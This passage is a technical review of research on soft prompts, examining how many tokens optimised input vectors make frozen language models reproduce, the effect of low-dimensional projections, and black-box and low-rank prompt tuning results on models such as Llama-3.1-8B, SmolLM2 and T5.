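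With Llama-3.1-8B, the mean length was 1,438 tokens, with a standard deviation of 380 across passages. For comparison, Tarasov and colleagues ran the fixed-length method on targets of 1,568 tokens. It reached 99.96% accuracy under teacher forcing but only about 40% under greedy decoding. Elsewhere in the same paper, the greedy figures for this model and target length are far lower:

| Where the figures appear | Teacher-forced accuracy | Greedy accuracy | Wrong tokens per passage |
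|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 99.96% | 40.4% | about 0.6 |
| Appendix comparison | 99.72% | 1.3% | about 4 |
| Analysis of early errors | 99.07% | 0.4% | about 15 |

The last column, calculated here from the teacher-forced accuracy, suggests an explanation. With an average of 0.6 errors per passage, many passages must have had none. The main comparison also has a standard deviation of 48.6 points in greedy accuracy, almost exactly what one would get if 40% of the passages were reproduced in full and the rest hardly at all. With an average of 4 or 15 errors, almost every passage has at least one, and in the analysis of early errors every passage had a mistake at the first token. Those runs averaged just over 99% accuracy, as if the optimiser had stopped once it passed 99%.

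Sample size does not explain the gap, since the analysis of early errors used 50 passages, the usual number for the main experiments. It may explain a second discrepancy. The appendix comparison gives progressive cramming a mean of 1,064 tokens instead of 1,438, and the 1,064 figure matches a set of trial runs on only ten passages. With a standard deviation near 400, a mean over ten passages is uncertain by more than 100 tokens either way.

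The main comparison lists progressive cramming at 100% greedy accuracy. Perfect teacher-forced ranking guarantees this only if teacher forcing and greedy decoding compute identical scores, and in practice the scores differ slightly. The order in which the attention software adds numbers depends on the length of the text, which is fixed under teacher forcing but grows during greedy decoding. This changes the last digits of the scores, and because the optimiser stops as soon as the right token is barely ahead, a tiny change can put another token first. Tarasov and colleagues measured 68.5% greedy accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B with ordinary decoding. Decoding with passes of constant length, as in training, recovered most of the lost tokens.

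They also made the vectors more robust by requiring each correct token to outscore every other token by a set margin. With a margin of one unit in the model's raw scores, and extra weight in the loss on tokens that fell short, greedy accuracy rose to 100%, but the mean length fell to 700 tokens. That length, about half the headline figure, is the better estimate of how much text one vector can reliably make Llama-3.1-8B write with a normal decoder.

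### What the stopping point measures

The first failure marks the point where a particular optimiser ran out of steps, and a better one can often get further. Kuratov and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 throughout and reported 160 tokens for Pythia-1.4B. They concluded that older models such as Pythia use much less of a vector's theoretical capacity than newer ones, and proposed this share as a sign of how well a model was trained. In trials on ten passages, Tarasov and colleagues obtained a mean of 188 tokens for the same model with a learning rate of 0.01 and 558 with a rate of 1.0, so much of the shortfall, at least for Pythia-1.4B, came from the optimiser. Confining the search to fewer coordinates also raises the count for several models, which could not happen if the unrestricted runs had reached a true limit.

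The number of optimisation steps per token gives some support to measuring capacity in bits. Tarasov and colleagues compared the steps spent on each new token with the token's surprisal, which is its loss in bits for the unaided model. Predictable tokens took few steps, and most of the steps went to surprising ones. The rank correlation was between 0.44 and 0.59 in four models (1 would be a perfect match), and it remained after they controlled for the token's position. It was positive in all 50 passages for each model.

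Adding exactly one token at a time did not matter much. On SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, steps of 1, 32 and 128 tokens gave mean lengths of 334, 367 and 335 tokens. Doubling the target each time and then searching back from the first failure did worse, at 241 to 273 tokens.

In another test on this model, Tarasov and colleagues placed up to 1,024 tokens of ordinary text (a page or two) between the vector and the passage the model had to produce. The vector could still force about 360 tokens, slightly more than without the intervening text.

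### Depth and width of the frozen model

To find out what in the frozen model limits the length of the reproduced text, Tarasov and colleagues cut several models down to their first few layers. They briefly retrained each one on ordinary text to repair the damage, froze it again, and ran progressive cramming on 50 passages. The table gives the mean number of tokens reproduced.

| Model (total layers) | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | All layers |
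|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B (24) | 50 | 241 | 404 | 455 | 335 |
| SmolLM3-3B (36) | 20 | 39 | 114 | 300 | – |
| Qwen3-4B (36) | 79 | 147 | 192 | 421 | 512 |
| Qwen3-8B (36) | 119 | 180 | 304 | 625 | 774 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32) | 97 | 184 | 400 | – | 1,438 |

Each added layer helps, up to eight layers. But SmolLM2-1.7B did better with eight layers than with all 24, and with two or four layers it beat models several times its size. These results don't fit Tarasov and colleagues' conclusion that capacity rises steadily with both depth and model size. The repair may partly explain them, since the shortened models had extra training that the full ones did not.

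To test the effect of width, they kept eight layers of each of three SmolLM2 models. With input vectors of 576, 960 and 2,048 numbers, the mean lengths of the text held were 42, 85 and 429 tokens. The longest vector was 3.6 times as long as the shortest but held about ten times as much text, so the vector's size can't fully explain the increase. Wider models also have more weights in every layer to turn the vector into text.

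With trained vectors at every layer, as in prefix-tuning, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 4,096 tokens, about ten times as many as from a single input vector. This method used 16 times as many trained numbers.

### What a successful vector establishes

A successful search proves that some input makes the frozen model produce the text, and that gradient descent can find that input. It gives little evidence about whether the model had any tendency to write that text. Tarasov and colleagues replaced all the transformer layers of SmolLM2-1.7B with random ones and kept only the trained input and output tables. Progressive cramming still reproduced 148 tokens on average, compared with 335 for the intact model. Randomising the output table, which turns the network's final vectors into token scores, had a much larger effect, leaving only 33 tokens. A good part of the effect therefore doesn't depend on anything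 the layers learned in training.

Success with a vector also does not show that a text prompt would do the same. Each token in a hard prompt for a Llama 3 model carries at most 16.97 bits. The single vectors for Llama-3.1-8B lowered the loss on book passages by about 4,866 bits on average. A text prompt would need at least 287 tokens to supply that much information, even if the model used every bit. A person could paste in the whole passage and ask the model to repeat it, but the prompt would then be longer than the output.

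## Experiments that confine the search for an exact text to a subspace

In the exact-text experiments so far, the optimiser could change every number in the vector. Tarasov and colleagues also ran progressive cramming, which extends the target one token at a time, with the vector expressed through a small number of coordinates. The models then reproduced longer texts, about three times as long in two cases. The optimiser was also changing the subspace, however, so these results don't show that 256 coordinates, or even 32, can specify hundreds of tokens. When Tarasov and colleagues froze the subspace, the models reproduced fewer than ten tokens on average.

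### The vector as Wz + b

The projected search writes the input vector as

e = Wz + b

Here e is a soft prompt of one d-dimensional vector, z holds the k coordinates, W is the projection matrix, and b is a d-dimensional offset. This is the earlier formula P = P₀ + Az with different letters. For each text, the optimiser trains W, z and b from random starting values. The experimenter can then compute Wz + b once and keep only the result, so the model receives an ordinary input vector.

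The main comparison used 50 book passages per model. The table shows the mean information gain and the mean length of the opening that each model reproduced without error under teacher forcing.

| Model | k | Tokens, unrestricted | Tokens, projected | Gain in bits, unrestricted | Gain in bits, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 256 | 1,438 | 1,697 | 4,391 | 4,814 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 256 | 430 | 500 | 1,639 | 1,874 |
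| SmolLM2-1.7B | 256 | 335 | 957 | 1,208 | 3,271 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 32 | 214 | 697 | 783 | 2,141 |

The improvements for SmolLM2 and Gemma are far too large to be chance. Llama improved by 18% in tokens and about 10% in bits, but the difference in bits is small relative to the spread between passages (the standard deviation is over 1,400 bits in both conditions). On fan fiction, the projection again roughly doubled the length for SmolLM2 and Gemma and added about 10% for Pythia.

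Like the unrestricted lengths, these lengths overstate how much text greedy decoding reproduces. When training used the one-unit margin and gave extra weight to tokens that fell short of it, greedy decoding reproduced the projected vectors' targets in full for all four models. The targets averaged 843 tokens for Llama, 532 for SmolLM2, 462 for Gemma and 222 for Pythia. Unrestricted vectors trained in the same way averaged 700 tokens for Llama, 239 for SmolLM2, 156 for Gemma and 315 for Pythia, so under this stricter standard the projection reduced the length for Pythia.

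### Changing the number of coordinates

In an appendix, Tarasov and colleagues vary k from 32 to 512. These runs appear to use only ten passages, since the unrestricted figures match those from a set of ten-passage trials and differ from the figures above. The entries are mean token counts.

| Model | Unrestricted | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 | k = 256 | k = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,064 | 1,745 | 1,835 | 1,835 | 1,731 | 1,653 |
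| Pythia-1.4B | 544 | 358 | 393 | 373 | 376 | 416 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 370 | 336 | 403 | 432 | 488 | 557 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 287 | 234 | 215 | 276 | 253 | 217 |

In this table, the projection lowers the count for Pythia and Gemma at every k, and for SmolLM2 at k = 32. Gemma's results vary too much between passages for the differences in its row to mean much. Pythia's drop is clear, but it may have little to do with k.

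The reason is the learning rate, which sets how far the optimiser moves at each step. The appendix gives a rate of 0.01 for projected runs, while the unrestricted runs in the table used 0.5 for Pythia and 0.1 for the other models. The distances the vectors travelled suggest that the sweep did use the lower rate. With 256 coordinates, Pythia's vector moved about 2,100 units in total during the sweep, compared with 598,000 in the main comparison, where the projected run is labelled with a rate of 0.5. At 0.01, an unrestricted search with Pythia reproduced only 188 tokens, about half as many as the projected runs, so the projection may have helped Pythia at equal rates. Llama's unrestricted search reproduced 1,298 tokens at 0.01, and measured against that count, its improvement at k = 32 falls from 64% to 34%. Tarasov and colleagues list no unrestricted run at 0.01 for SmolLM2 or Gemma.

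If k limited which vectors the search could reach, the counts should rise with k until the limit stopped mattering. Only SmolLM2's counts follow that pattern throughout. Llama's counts are highest with 64 or 128 coordinates and then fall.

### The numbers hidden in the basis

Here k does not limit the reachable vectors, because the optimiser can set b to anything. W and b together contain (k + 1)d trained numbers, 33 times as many as e for k = 32 and 257 times as many for k = 256.

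The information gains confirm that the coordinates do not carry the text by themselves. Thirty-two coordinates of 16 bits hold 512 bits, but Gemma's mean gain with 32 coordinates was 2,141 bits. Llama's gain with the same number was 5,312 bits, more than ten times what the coordinates can hold.

It may not be obvious that a gain can't exceed the number of bits in the coordinates, since a vector can prompt a model to recall a great deal that the vector doesn't contain. The limit comes from a short calculation, which is not in the paper. Suppose someone fixes W and b before seeing any text, so that the coordinates allow at most N = 2^512 different vectors. Write p(x) for the probability that the unaided model gives to a text x, and p(x | e) for its probability given the vector e. The gain G from the best vector then satisfies

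2^G = max p(x | e) / p(x)

where the maximum is over the N vectors. Now average 2^G over texts sampled from the unaided model. The weight p(x) cancels the denominator, which leaves the sum of max p(x | e) over all texts. For each single vector the probabilities of all texts of a given length add up to 1, so this sum is at most N. The average of 2^G is therefore at most 2^512, and a gain of 522 bits or more can occur for at most one such text in 1,024.

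Books are not samples from the model, so the limit could be exceeded slightly. A fixed offset that made the prose of old novels more likely would lower the loss on every book without using any coordinates. But to account for Gemma's excess of 1,629 bits over 697 tokens, it would have to save more than 2 bits per token. Real context seems to help much less than that. SmolLM2's average loss on these books was 4.09 bits per token over the first 128 tokens and 3.62 over the first 1,024. Storing the coordinates at 32 bits each would only double the 512 bits, which would not close the gap either. The rest of the information must be in W and b.

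The calculation cannot detect hidden numbers in every run. SmolLM2's gain of 3,271 bits would fit in 256 coordinates, which hold 4,096 bits, so the evidence in that case comes from freezing the basis.

### What the projection does for the optimiser

The projection doesn't shrink the set of reachable vectors, so the longer texts must come from an easier search. Tarasov and colleagues say the search is easier mainly because the optimiser keeps its running averages of past gradients (its momentum) in the low-dimensional coordinates.

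One can also work out how the projection changes a single step. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to e, and let η be the learning rate. Plain gradient descent on e alone would change it by −ηg. With W, z and b all in training, the changes are −ηgzᵀ for W, −ηWᵀg for z and −ηg for b. To first order they combine to give

Δe = −η [(1 + |z|²) g + WWᵀg]

The first term is a longer ordinary gradient step. The second is an additional step along the columns of W. Each update to W adds a multiple of the current gradient to its columns, so they gradually accumulate directions that were useful earlier, and the search moves faster in those directions.

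Tarasov and colleagues used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each number's update to roughly the size of the learning rate. This lengthens the step more. The updates to b and to every entry in the corresponding row of W all move an entry of e in the same direction, so the step grows by a factor of about 1 + Σ|zⱼ|. If the coordinates have a typical size of 1, this factor is 33 for k = 32 and 257 for k = 256. Gemma's vector did travel 31 times as far from one solution to the next with the 32-coordinate projection as without it. With 256 coordinates, the ratio was 39 for Llama, 92 for Pythia and 126 for SmolLM2.

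Longer steps do help some models. On 50 passages, raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 1.0 increased SmolLM2's unrestricted count from 335 to 500 tokens, still far below the 957 with the projection. The tests stopped at a rate of 1.0, so it is unknown how an unrestricted search would perform with steps as long as the projection's. Step length is a weaker explanation for Llama, because its unrestricted counts did not consistently improve at higher rates.

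For two of the four models, other changes to the training worked at least as well as the projection while leaving every number in the vector free to change. Llama reproduced 1,795 tokens, compared with 1,697 with the projection alone, when an added penalty kept its internal states in the first four layers close to those for the same text without the vector. Pythia reached 670 tokens, compared with 500 with the projection, after Tarasov and colleagues altered the loss to put less pressure on tokens that were already the model's top prediction. None of the unrestricted runs for SmolLM2 came near the 957 tokens it reached with the projection, and the best for Gemma, on ten passages, was 558. The projection therefore seems useful for optimisation, particularly for SmolLM2 and Gemma, but similar improvements are possible without restricting the vector to a subspace.

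### One basis for fifty texts

To test whether different texts could share a subspace, Tarasov and colleagues trained a single W and b on 50 passages at once, giving each passage its own 256 coordinates. They then froze W and b and optimised only the coordinates for 50 new passages. The model was SmolLM2-1.7B, whose input vectors have 2,048 numbers.

| Setting | What the optimiser trains | Mean tokens | Mean gain in bits |
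|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted vector | 2,048 numbers per text | 335 | 1,208 |
| Separate basis for each text | W, b and 256 coordinates per text | 957 | 3,271 |
| One basis for 50 texts | 256 coordinates per text, with W and b in common | 742 | 2,566 |
| The same basis, frozen, on 50 new texts | 256 coordinates per text | 8.7 | 36 |

Tarasov and colleagues conclude from the joint run that a single basis can serve an entire corpus, but with only 50 texts such a basis always exists. Any two points lie on a line, any three lie on a plane, and any 50 lie in an affine subspace of at most 49 dimensions. One text's solution can serve as b, and the differences between it and the other 49 solutions can serve as columns of W, which leaves 207 of the 256 columns unused. One basis would therefore fit all 50 solutions even if they had nothing in common. The joint run would need more than 257 texts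 for its success to be evidence of shared structure.

Freezing the basis is the proper test, because the optimiser can then adapt only the coordinates to the new text. With the basis frozen, it reached a mean of 8.7 tokens (standard deviation 6.8 across passages), typically no more than half a sentence, and a mean gain of 36 bits (standard deviation 29).

The subspace contains enough distinct points to label much longer texts, so a shortage of labels does not explain this result. At 16 bits each, 256 coordinates can index every text of up to 241 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary, and slightly longer ones in SmolLM2's smaller vocabulary. The frozen basis reached about one twenty-eighth of that length. In bits, it delivered 36 of a possible 4,096, or less than 1%. It also fell short of a rough estimate of 17 tokens of prose, based on Meyer and colleagues' measurements of Llama-3.2-1B. That model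 has vectors of the same size, but the two models and procedures differ.

Tarasov and colleagues take the collapse as evidence that the subspace of valid solutions is specific to each text, and that W and b had adapted to the coordinates they were trained with. This is plausible, but freezing the basis also removes the two terms in Δe that come from training W and b, so the search loses whatever help they gave. The coordinates may also differ in how much they affect the vector. If joint training concentrated the basis on about 50 directions, most of the 256 coordinates would barely move it. Even 49 working coordinates would hold 784 bits, so there was room for a better result than 36. The test covers only one model and one k, and it doesn't show whether the frozen subspace contained no solutions for longer texts or the optimiser failed to find them.

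### The missing random basis

The natural control is to draw W and b at random, freeze them, and train only the 256 coordinates on the same passages. If this also gave about nine tokens, the basis learned from other texts would be no better than a random one. If it gave 50, the learned basis would be worse, and the 8.7 would mostly reflect how much it had over-specialised to those texts. Tarasov and colleagues do not report this experiment in the main text or the appendices, so their results do not show how many tokens k coordinates can specify in a subspace chosen without regard to the text.

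In an appendix, they argue that valid solutions are so densely spread that even a random k-dimensional subspace would meet them, and that this is why projection preserves quality. Their projected runs can't support the claim, because the optimiser could move the subspace to wherever the solutions were. The frozen basis is some evidence against it, since that subspace, like a random one, was chosen without regard to the new texts. The claim is also geometrically demanding. By the rule that Araya and colleagues proved for flat sets, a random 256-dimensional slice of a 2,048-dimensional space meets the solutions only if they fill at least 1,792 dimensions. If the solutions instead form patches with some width, they can fill all 2,048 dimensions and still be too small for most slices to hit.

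Subramani and colleagues came closest to running the control in their LSTM experiments with a fixed random matrix. They used ten random starts and ten random matrices for 100 sentences of news text. Their largest model, which had an internal state of 4,096 numbers, reproduced at least 99% of the tokens correctly when z also had 4,096 coordinates, and did worse when z had fewer. A medium-sized model with an internal state of 2,048 numbers reached at least 84% when z had 2,048 coordinates.

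Counting can't explain why Subramani and colleagues needed so many coordinates. Their vocabulary had 20,234 tokens, or 14.3 bits per token, so even the smallest z they tried, with 128 coordinates, could at 16 bits per coordinate give a distinct value to every text of up to 143 tokens. Their decoder stopped at 100 tokens, so accuracy in a fixed random subspace fell well before z had too few values to distinguish the texts. It is uncertain how far this applies to soft prompts, because they added the projected vector to the network's state at every step, while a soft prompt enters once at the input.

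### The path of the optimiser

Tarasov and colleagues introduced the projection because the vector seemed to follow a low-dimensional path during progressive cramming. This path through the input space consists of the successive solutions for a passage, one for each added token. Principal component analysis measures how many directions the path uses by finding perpendicular directions, called principal components, and ranking them by how much of the solutions' variance lies along each.

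In an input space of 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions, 30 to 100 components captured 99% of a path's variance. In the main runs, the average was 83 components for Llama-3.1-8B, 50 for Pythia-1.4B, 33 for SmolLM2-1.7B and 31 for Gemma-3-4B.

Almost any path made of successive small steps has few principal components, so these numbers are less surprising than they look. Points close together in time are also close together in space, and the slow drift from one end of the path to the other accounts for most of the variance. In a long random walk through a space with thousands of dimensions, the first component alone accounts for about 61% of the variance, and about 60 components account for 99%. Tarasov and colleagues checked this by comparing each path with a random walk that used the same step lengths in random directions. SmolLM2-1.7B's path needed 33 components, compared with 41 for its random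 walk. The paths of the two smaller SmolLM2 models also needed slightly fewer components than their random walks. Llama-3.1-8B's path needed 83, compared with 51 for its random walk, so it spread over more directions than chance would produce.

The number of components also depends on how the experimenter runs the search. When SmolLM2's target grew by 128 tokens at a time, the average number fell from 33 to 2.4, although the model still reproduced about 335 tokens. The path then had only three or four points, which can't spread over more than two or three directions. For Llama, raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 1.0 increased the number from 41 to 187 but barely changed the length of the text.

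The paths are also jagged. Llama's largest jump between consecutive solutions was about 22 times its median jump, and large jumps tended to follow one another, as did small ones. A path's direction depends on the exact tokens. In one example, Tarasov and colleagues kept the first 64 tokens of a passage and shuffled the remaining words, replaced them with the model's own continuation, or put them in lower case. The paths coincided up to the edit and separated immediately after it, even in the lower-case version, which had the same meaning.

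### How far apart the solutions are

An optimisation path can be narrow even when the set of vectors that work is wide. To study the set itself, Tarasov and colleagues compared runs that started from the same vector and aimed at the same text but used different learning rates. They took every case in which at least two runs had perfectly reproduced the same opening of the text, about 200 to 240 for each of four models, and measured the angle between the runs' total displacements from the starting vector.

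The displacements were nearly perpendicular. Their mean cosine (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) ranged from 0.04 for Gemma to 0.24 for Pythia. Cosines between unrelated directions in spaces this large typically have a magnitude of about 0.02, so the displacements have a small component in common. The solutions were about equally good, with information gains that varied by less than 2%. They were about 1.5 to 1.6 times as far from one another as from the starting point. This follows largely from the angles, because two perpendicular displacements of equal length end 1.41 times that length apart, and unequal lengths raise the ratio.

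This rules out a solution set confined to the directions of a single path, but it is weaker evidence of how many dimensions the set has. Each text contributed at most four solutions, one per learning rate, and four displacements span at most four dimensions. The claim that the set is high-dimensional is therefore an extrapolation from small groups, although a reasonable one given how consistently the displacements pointed in different directions.

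The solutions shared a starting vector, so they were not independent, although the paper's conclusion describes them as independently optimised. Tarasov and colleagues acknowledge the shared start in the appendix and suggest repeating the test with random restarts at a fixed learning rate, which they expect to make the solutions even more diverse. Mezentsev and Oseledets had already used random restarts in their two-vector experiments, where the solutions for a passage appeared to form a connected but curved region. Such a region can be wide overall and still have little room around any one point.

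The region around each point that reproduces the target shrinks as the target gets longer. For ten passages and four models, Tarasov and colleagues laid a grid of 3,600 points over the plane of the path's first two principal components and counted the points where teacher-forced accuracy exceeded 90%. The share of such points fell about a hundredfold from the start of the path to its end. If the region shrinks equally in both directions, its width falls about tenfold. The grid covers only a two-dimensional slice, and the region of perfect reproduction must be smaller because 90% is a lenient threshold.

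### Rebuilding a vector from its main components

Tarasov and colleagues tried to rebuild a working vector by keeping only its coordinates along the leading components of Llama's path. Near-perfect teacher-forced accuracy required substantially more than 83 components, even though 83 capture 99% of the variance in the path.

Variance is a squared distance, so losing 1% of it leaves an error of about 10% of the typical distance. If the points on a path are typically 50 units from their average, a rebuilt vector would be about 5 units from the original. It would fall outside the region that reproduces the text if that region were only 2 units wide at that stage. The region is narrowest at the end of the path, where the vector has to reproduce the longest text.

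The errors appeared first at the opening tokens, often at the first one. This is probably because the model predicts the first token from the vector alone, whereas under teacher forcing it predicts each later token from the vector and the correct preceding text. Such early errors usually ruin greedy decoding, so a subspace may not contain a vector that makes the model write a given text, even if the subspace is fitted to that text's own path and has as many dimensions as the 99% figure suggests.

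## Experiments that tune prompts for tasks in a subspace

A soft prompt needs far less information to get correct answers from a model on many inputs than to make it produce an exact text. Labelling 32 reviews as positive or negative takes at most 32 bits, while the vectors that Kuratov and colleagues optimised for Llama-3.1-8B supplied nearly 4,900 bits about each book passage. The model can often do much of the task already, so the prompt mainly has to direct that ability. Task experiments also include fixed random projections, the control missing from Tarasov and colleagues' work on exact texts.

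### Black-box tuning

Sun, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service*, wanted to tune prompts without gradients for models that companies offer only as a service. Their method uses only the model's scores for each candidate prompt, but the service must accept vectors as input.

The model was RoBERTa-Large, which fills in a blank in a text instead of continuing it. To classify a review, the experimenter adds "It was" and a blank, then compares the model's scores for "great" and "bad" in that position. By default the soft prompt has 50 vectors of 1,024 numbers, so D = 51,200, and the search has 500 coordinates. It runs as follows:

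1. Choose a starting prompt P₀, usually the embeddings of 50 random tokens.
2. Draw a random projection matrix A with 51,200 rows and 500 columns, and keep it fixed.
3. Sample 20 sets of coordinates z from a normal distribution.
4. For each z, query the model with the prompt P₀ + Az and the labelled examples, and compute the loss from its scores.
5. Move the distribution towards the candidates with the lowest loss, adjust its width and shape, and return to step 3.

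Steps 3 to 5 use an evolution strategy called CMA-ES. The default budget of 8,000 queries allows 400 rounds. CMA-ES stores the shape of its distribution in a square matrix, which has 250,000 entries for 500 coordinates but would have 2.6 billion for the full input space. The projection therefore makes CMA-ES practical, whether or not it also makes the problem easier.

Sun and colleagues found that, with a few labelled examples per class, black-box tuning outperformed handwritten prompts, worked examples placed in the prompt, gradient-based prompt tuning, and even fine-tuning of the whole model. A restricted search may overfit less on so little data.

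Some of the success may come from the starting prompt. For tasks that compare two sentences, Sun and colleagues pre-trained the starting prompt P₀ on MNLI, a large public dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. A follow-up, *BBTv2* (2022), lists poor performance on such entailment tasks as a limitation of the original method, though it did well on them with a pre-trained starting prompt.

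Cai, Huang and He (2026) later reran black-box tuning with 5,000 queries and 16 examples per class in *Projection-Free Evolution Strategies for Continuous Prompt Search*, and also got mixed results. Accuracy on the film-review dataset SST-2 was 88.0%, compared with 78.1% for a handwritten prompt, but it reached only 54.3% on RTE and QNLI, two sentence-pair tasks where guessing gives about 50%.

More recent work often avoids a direct search of this kind. *CBP-Tuning* (2025) cites evidence that black-box optimisation does not perform well enough on some tasks when applied directly to large models. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) describes fitting a statistical model to a small sample of the large model's outputs and using it to help train a proxy. This took 1.38% as many queries as an earlier query-intensive method.

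### Learning the subspace from related tasks

Zheng, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Black-box Prompt Tuning with Subspace Learning*, learned the matrix and the starting prompt from related tasks, instead of using a random matrix that doesn't depend on the task. They assumed that good prompts for similar tasks lie in a common subspace.

The training procedure repeatedly picks two source tasks. For each, it sets the coordinates to zero and improves them by gradient descent while the subspace stays fixed. It then adjusts the matrix and the starting prompt on fresh examples so that the tuned coordinates would have worked better. After training, the matrix and starting prompt stay frozen, and CMA-ES searches over 500 coordinates for a new task with 128 training examples.

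These prompts have 30 vectors at every layer of the network, or 276,480 numbers in total for the small model BERT-base. The 500 coordinates are under 0.2% of that. But the learned matrix has 138 million entries, slightly more than the 134 million weights that fine-tuning adjusts in the same experiment, so it can hold a lot of information about the source tasks.

For sentiment classification, Zheng and colleagues used four other sets of opinions and reviews as source tasks. On MR, a set of film reviews, the learned subspace gave 88.0% accuracy. A random subspace gave 84.6% or 85.2%, depending on how they had pre-trained its starting prompt. Changing the number of coordinates in the learned subspace had little effect on accuracy, which was 87.9% with 300 and 88.0% with 500 or 700.

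One reason is that the learned starting prompt left little room for tuning the coordinates to improve accuracy. It already scored 87.0% before any search on the new task. An ordinary pre-trained prompt scored 84.7% at the same stage, so searching a random subspace from it added almost nothing.

Tuning the coordinates helped more on a harder task, writing restaurant descriptions from data with GPT-2. In the learned subspace, it raised the BLEU score, which measures word overlap with reference texts, from 35.7 to 49.1. Random subspaces reached about 38.5, compared with 23.6 for an ordinary pre-trained prompt without any search. The search therefore gained about as much in a random subspace as in the learned one, and most of the final difference existed before the search. This comparison may understate the benefit of the learned matrix, since improving a better prompt is probably harder. Gradient-based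 tuning of all the prompt's numbers scored higher than either, at 56 to 57.

When Zheng and colleagues learned only the starting prompt and kept the matrix random, accuracy on MR fell to 74.2%. This seems to be evidence for the opposite conclusion, but that accuracy is also ten points below what an ordinary pre-trained prompt achieves without any search, so the ablation must have learned a poor starting prompt.

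Subspaces learned from a different kind of task give a fairer test of tuning the coordinates. Zheng and colleagues learned four subspaces from tasks such as fact checking and paraphrase detection, then used them for MR. The starting prompts scored between 49% and 54%, about the same as guessing, and the search raised accuracy to between 67% and 73%. Tuning five hundred coordinates can therefore improve accuracy in an unsuitable subspace, but it achieves much less than in a suitable one.

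### Low-rank prompts with a trained basis

In LoPT, each prompt vector is a weighted sum of a few shared rows, and the optimiser trains the rows as well as the weights. Guo and colleagues report that this loses little accuracy. With ten vectors and two shared rows, GPT-2 Large scored 92.1% on SST-2 and 91.9% on a news-topic dataset, compared with 92.8% and 91.8% for an unrestricted prompt. It still scored 90.5% on SST-2 with one shared row, which makes all ten vectors multiples of a single trained direction.

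On harder tasks, whether a low-rank prompt beats ordinary prompt tuning depends on whose baseline is used. For the T5-base model and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Guo and colleagues report 76.5% accuracy for a low-rank prompt with 3,940 trained numbers, and cite 63.7% for ordinary prompt tuning with 76,800. Wu, Hao and Mou (2025), in *Ultra-Low-Dimensional Prompt Tuning via Random Projection*, ran ordinary prompt tuning on the same model and task and obtained 80.4%.

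### Two coordinates per vector

Wu and colleagues removed the trained basis. They gave each vector of the soft prompt r coordinates of its own and used one frozen random matrix to expand them all to full width. With zᵢₖ for the coordinates of vector i and pₖⱼ for the entries of the random matrix, number j of vector i is

eᵢⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ zᵢₖ pₖⱼ + bⱼ

The shift vector b and the scale vector s are also trained, and all the vectors in the prompt share them.

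The paper describes its smallest setting, r = 2, as two-dimensional because each prompt vector has two coordinates. The prompt has 100 vectors, so it has 200 coordinates in total. T5-base has embeddings of width 768, so the shift and scale add 2 × 768 = 1,536 numbers, for a total of 1,736 trained numbers. This is 2.3% of the 100 × 768 = 76,800 numbers in an unrestricted prompt.

The table gives average scores for T5-base on two language-understanding benchmarks, GLUE and SuperGLUE, and on four question-answering datasets. These experiments used the full training sets, unlike the few-shot experiments.

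| Coordinates per vector | Coordinates in total | All trained numbers | GLUE | SuperGLUE | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 1,736 | 84.0 | 71.2 | 68.6 |
| 16 | 1,600 | 3,136 | 84.3 | 74.6 | 69.1 |
| 64 | 6,400 | 7,936 | 86.0 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| 256 | 25,600 | 27,136 | 85.5 | 74.8 | 72.8 |
| Unrestricted | 76,800 | 76,800 | 84.9 | 73.3 | 70.8 |

Wu and colleagues take the peak at 64 coordinates as a sign that a smaller space prevents overfitting. The SuperGLUE column is weak evidence for this because some of its test sets are tiny. CB has 28 test examples, and the model got 20 right with r = 2 and 27 with r = 64. The seven extra correct answers account for 5.0 of the 5.6 points between the two averages. WSC has 52 test examples, and the model scored exactly 67.3% at every r, as it would if it always gave the same answer.

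Question answering is a better guide to the effect of dimension, because the test sets are large and Wu and colleagues averaged three runs. Scores rose at nearly every step as the number of coordinates per vector increased from 2 to 256, for a total gain of 4.2 points. Accuracy also rose on WinoGrande, a commonsense reasoning test with two choices per question, from 49.5% with 2 coordinates per vector, which is no better than guessing, to 57.6% with 256. Two coordinates per vector are enough for some easy tasks, such as SST-2 (92.9%, compared with 94.4% for an unrestricted prompt), but not for harder ones.

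For the same number of trained values, many vectors restricted to a low-dimensional subspace worked better than a few unrestricted vectors. With about 2,000 trained values, the 560-million-parameter model Bloomz scored 52.4 on the question-answering set HotpotQA using 100 restricted vectors, and 42.9 using about two unrestricted vectors. With 28,000 trained values, the gap was only about two points.

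### How much the shift and scale contribute

With r = 2, the shift and scale make up 88% of the trained numbers, so much of the result could come from them. In an ablation on SST-2, Wu and colleagues removed both and trained only the coordinates. The training loss stayed high, so two coordinates per vector in a purely random basis were not enough, even for an easy task. Adding the shift helped substantially, especially with two coordinates per vector, and adding the scale helped further.

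The shift and scale remove much of the restriction that the frozen matrix seems to impose. With r = 2 and no shift or scale, every vector in the prompt lies in one random plane through the origin. The shift can move this plane anywhere. The scale can tilt it, because choosing sⱼ = vⱼ / p₁ⱼ turns the first row of the random matrix into any desired direction v. The trained plane can therefore contain any straight line in the 768-dimensional space. This makes the method something between a fixed random projection and the jointly trained one in LoPT, and its search has more than 200 dimensions.

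Wu and colleagues obtained very similar shifts with different values of r, which suggests that the shift supplies something the task needs regardless of the random matrix. The scales were nearly unrelated to one another, as expected if each had adapted to its own matrix.

The imbalance is greater for Llama 3.2. These prompts had only ten vectors, so with r = 2 the 1-billion-parameter model has 20 coordinates and 4,096 shift and scale numbers, and the coordinates make up less than 0.5% of the trained numbers. With this prompt, the model solved 39.7% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, compared with 40.2% with ten unrestricted vectors and 34.3% with four worked examples in the prompt. For the 3-billion-parameter model, raising r from 2 to 256 improved the score only from 65.6% to 66.4%.

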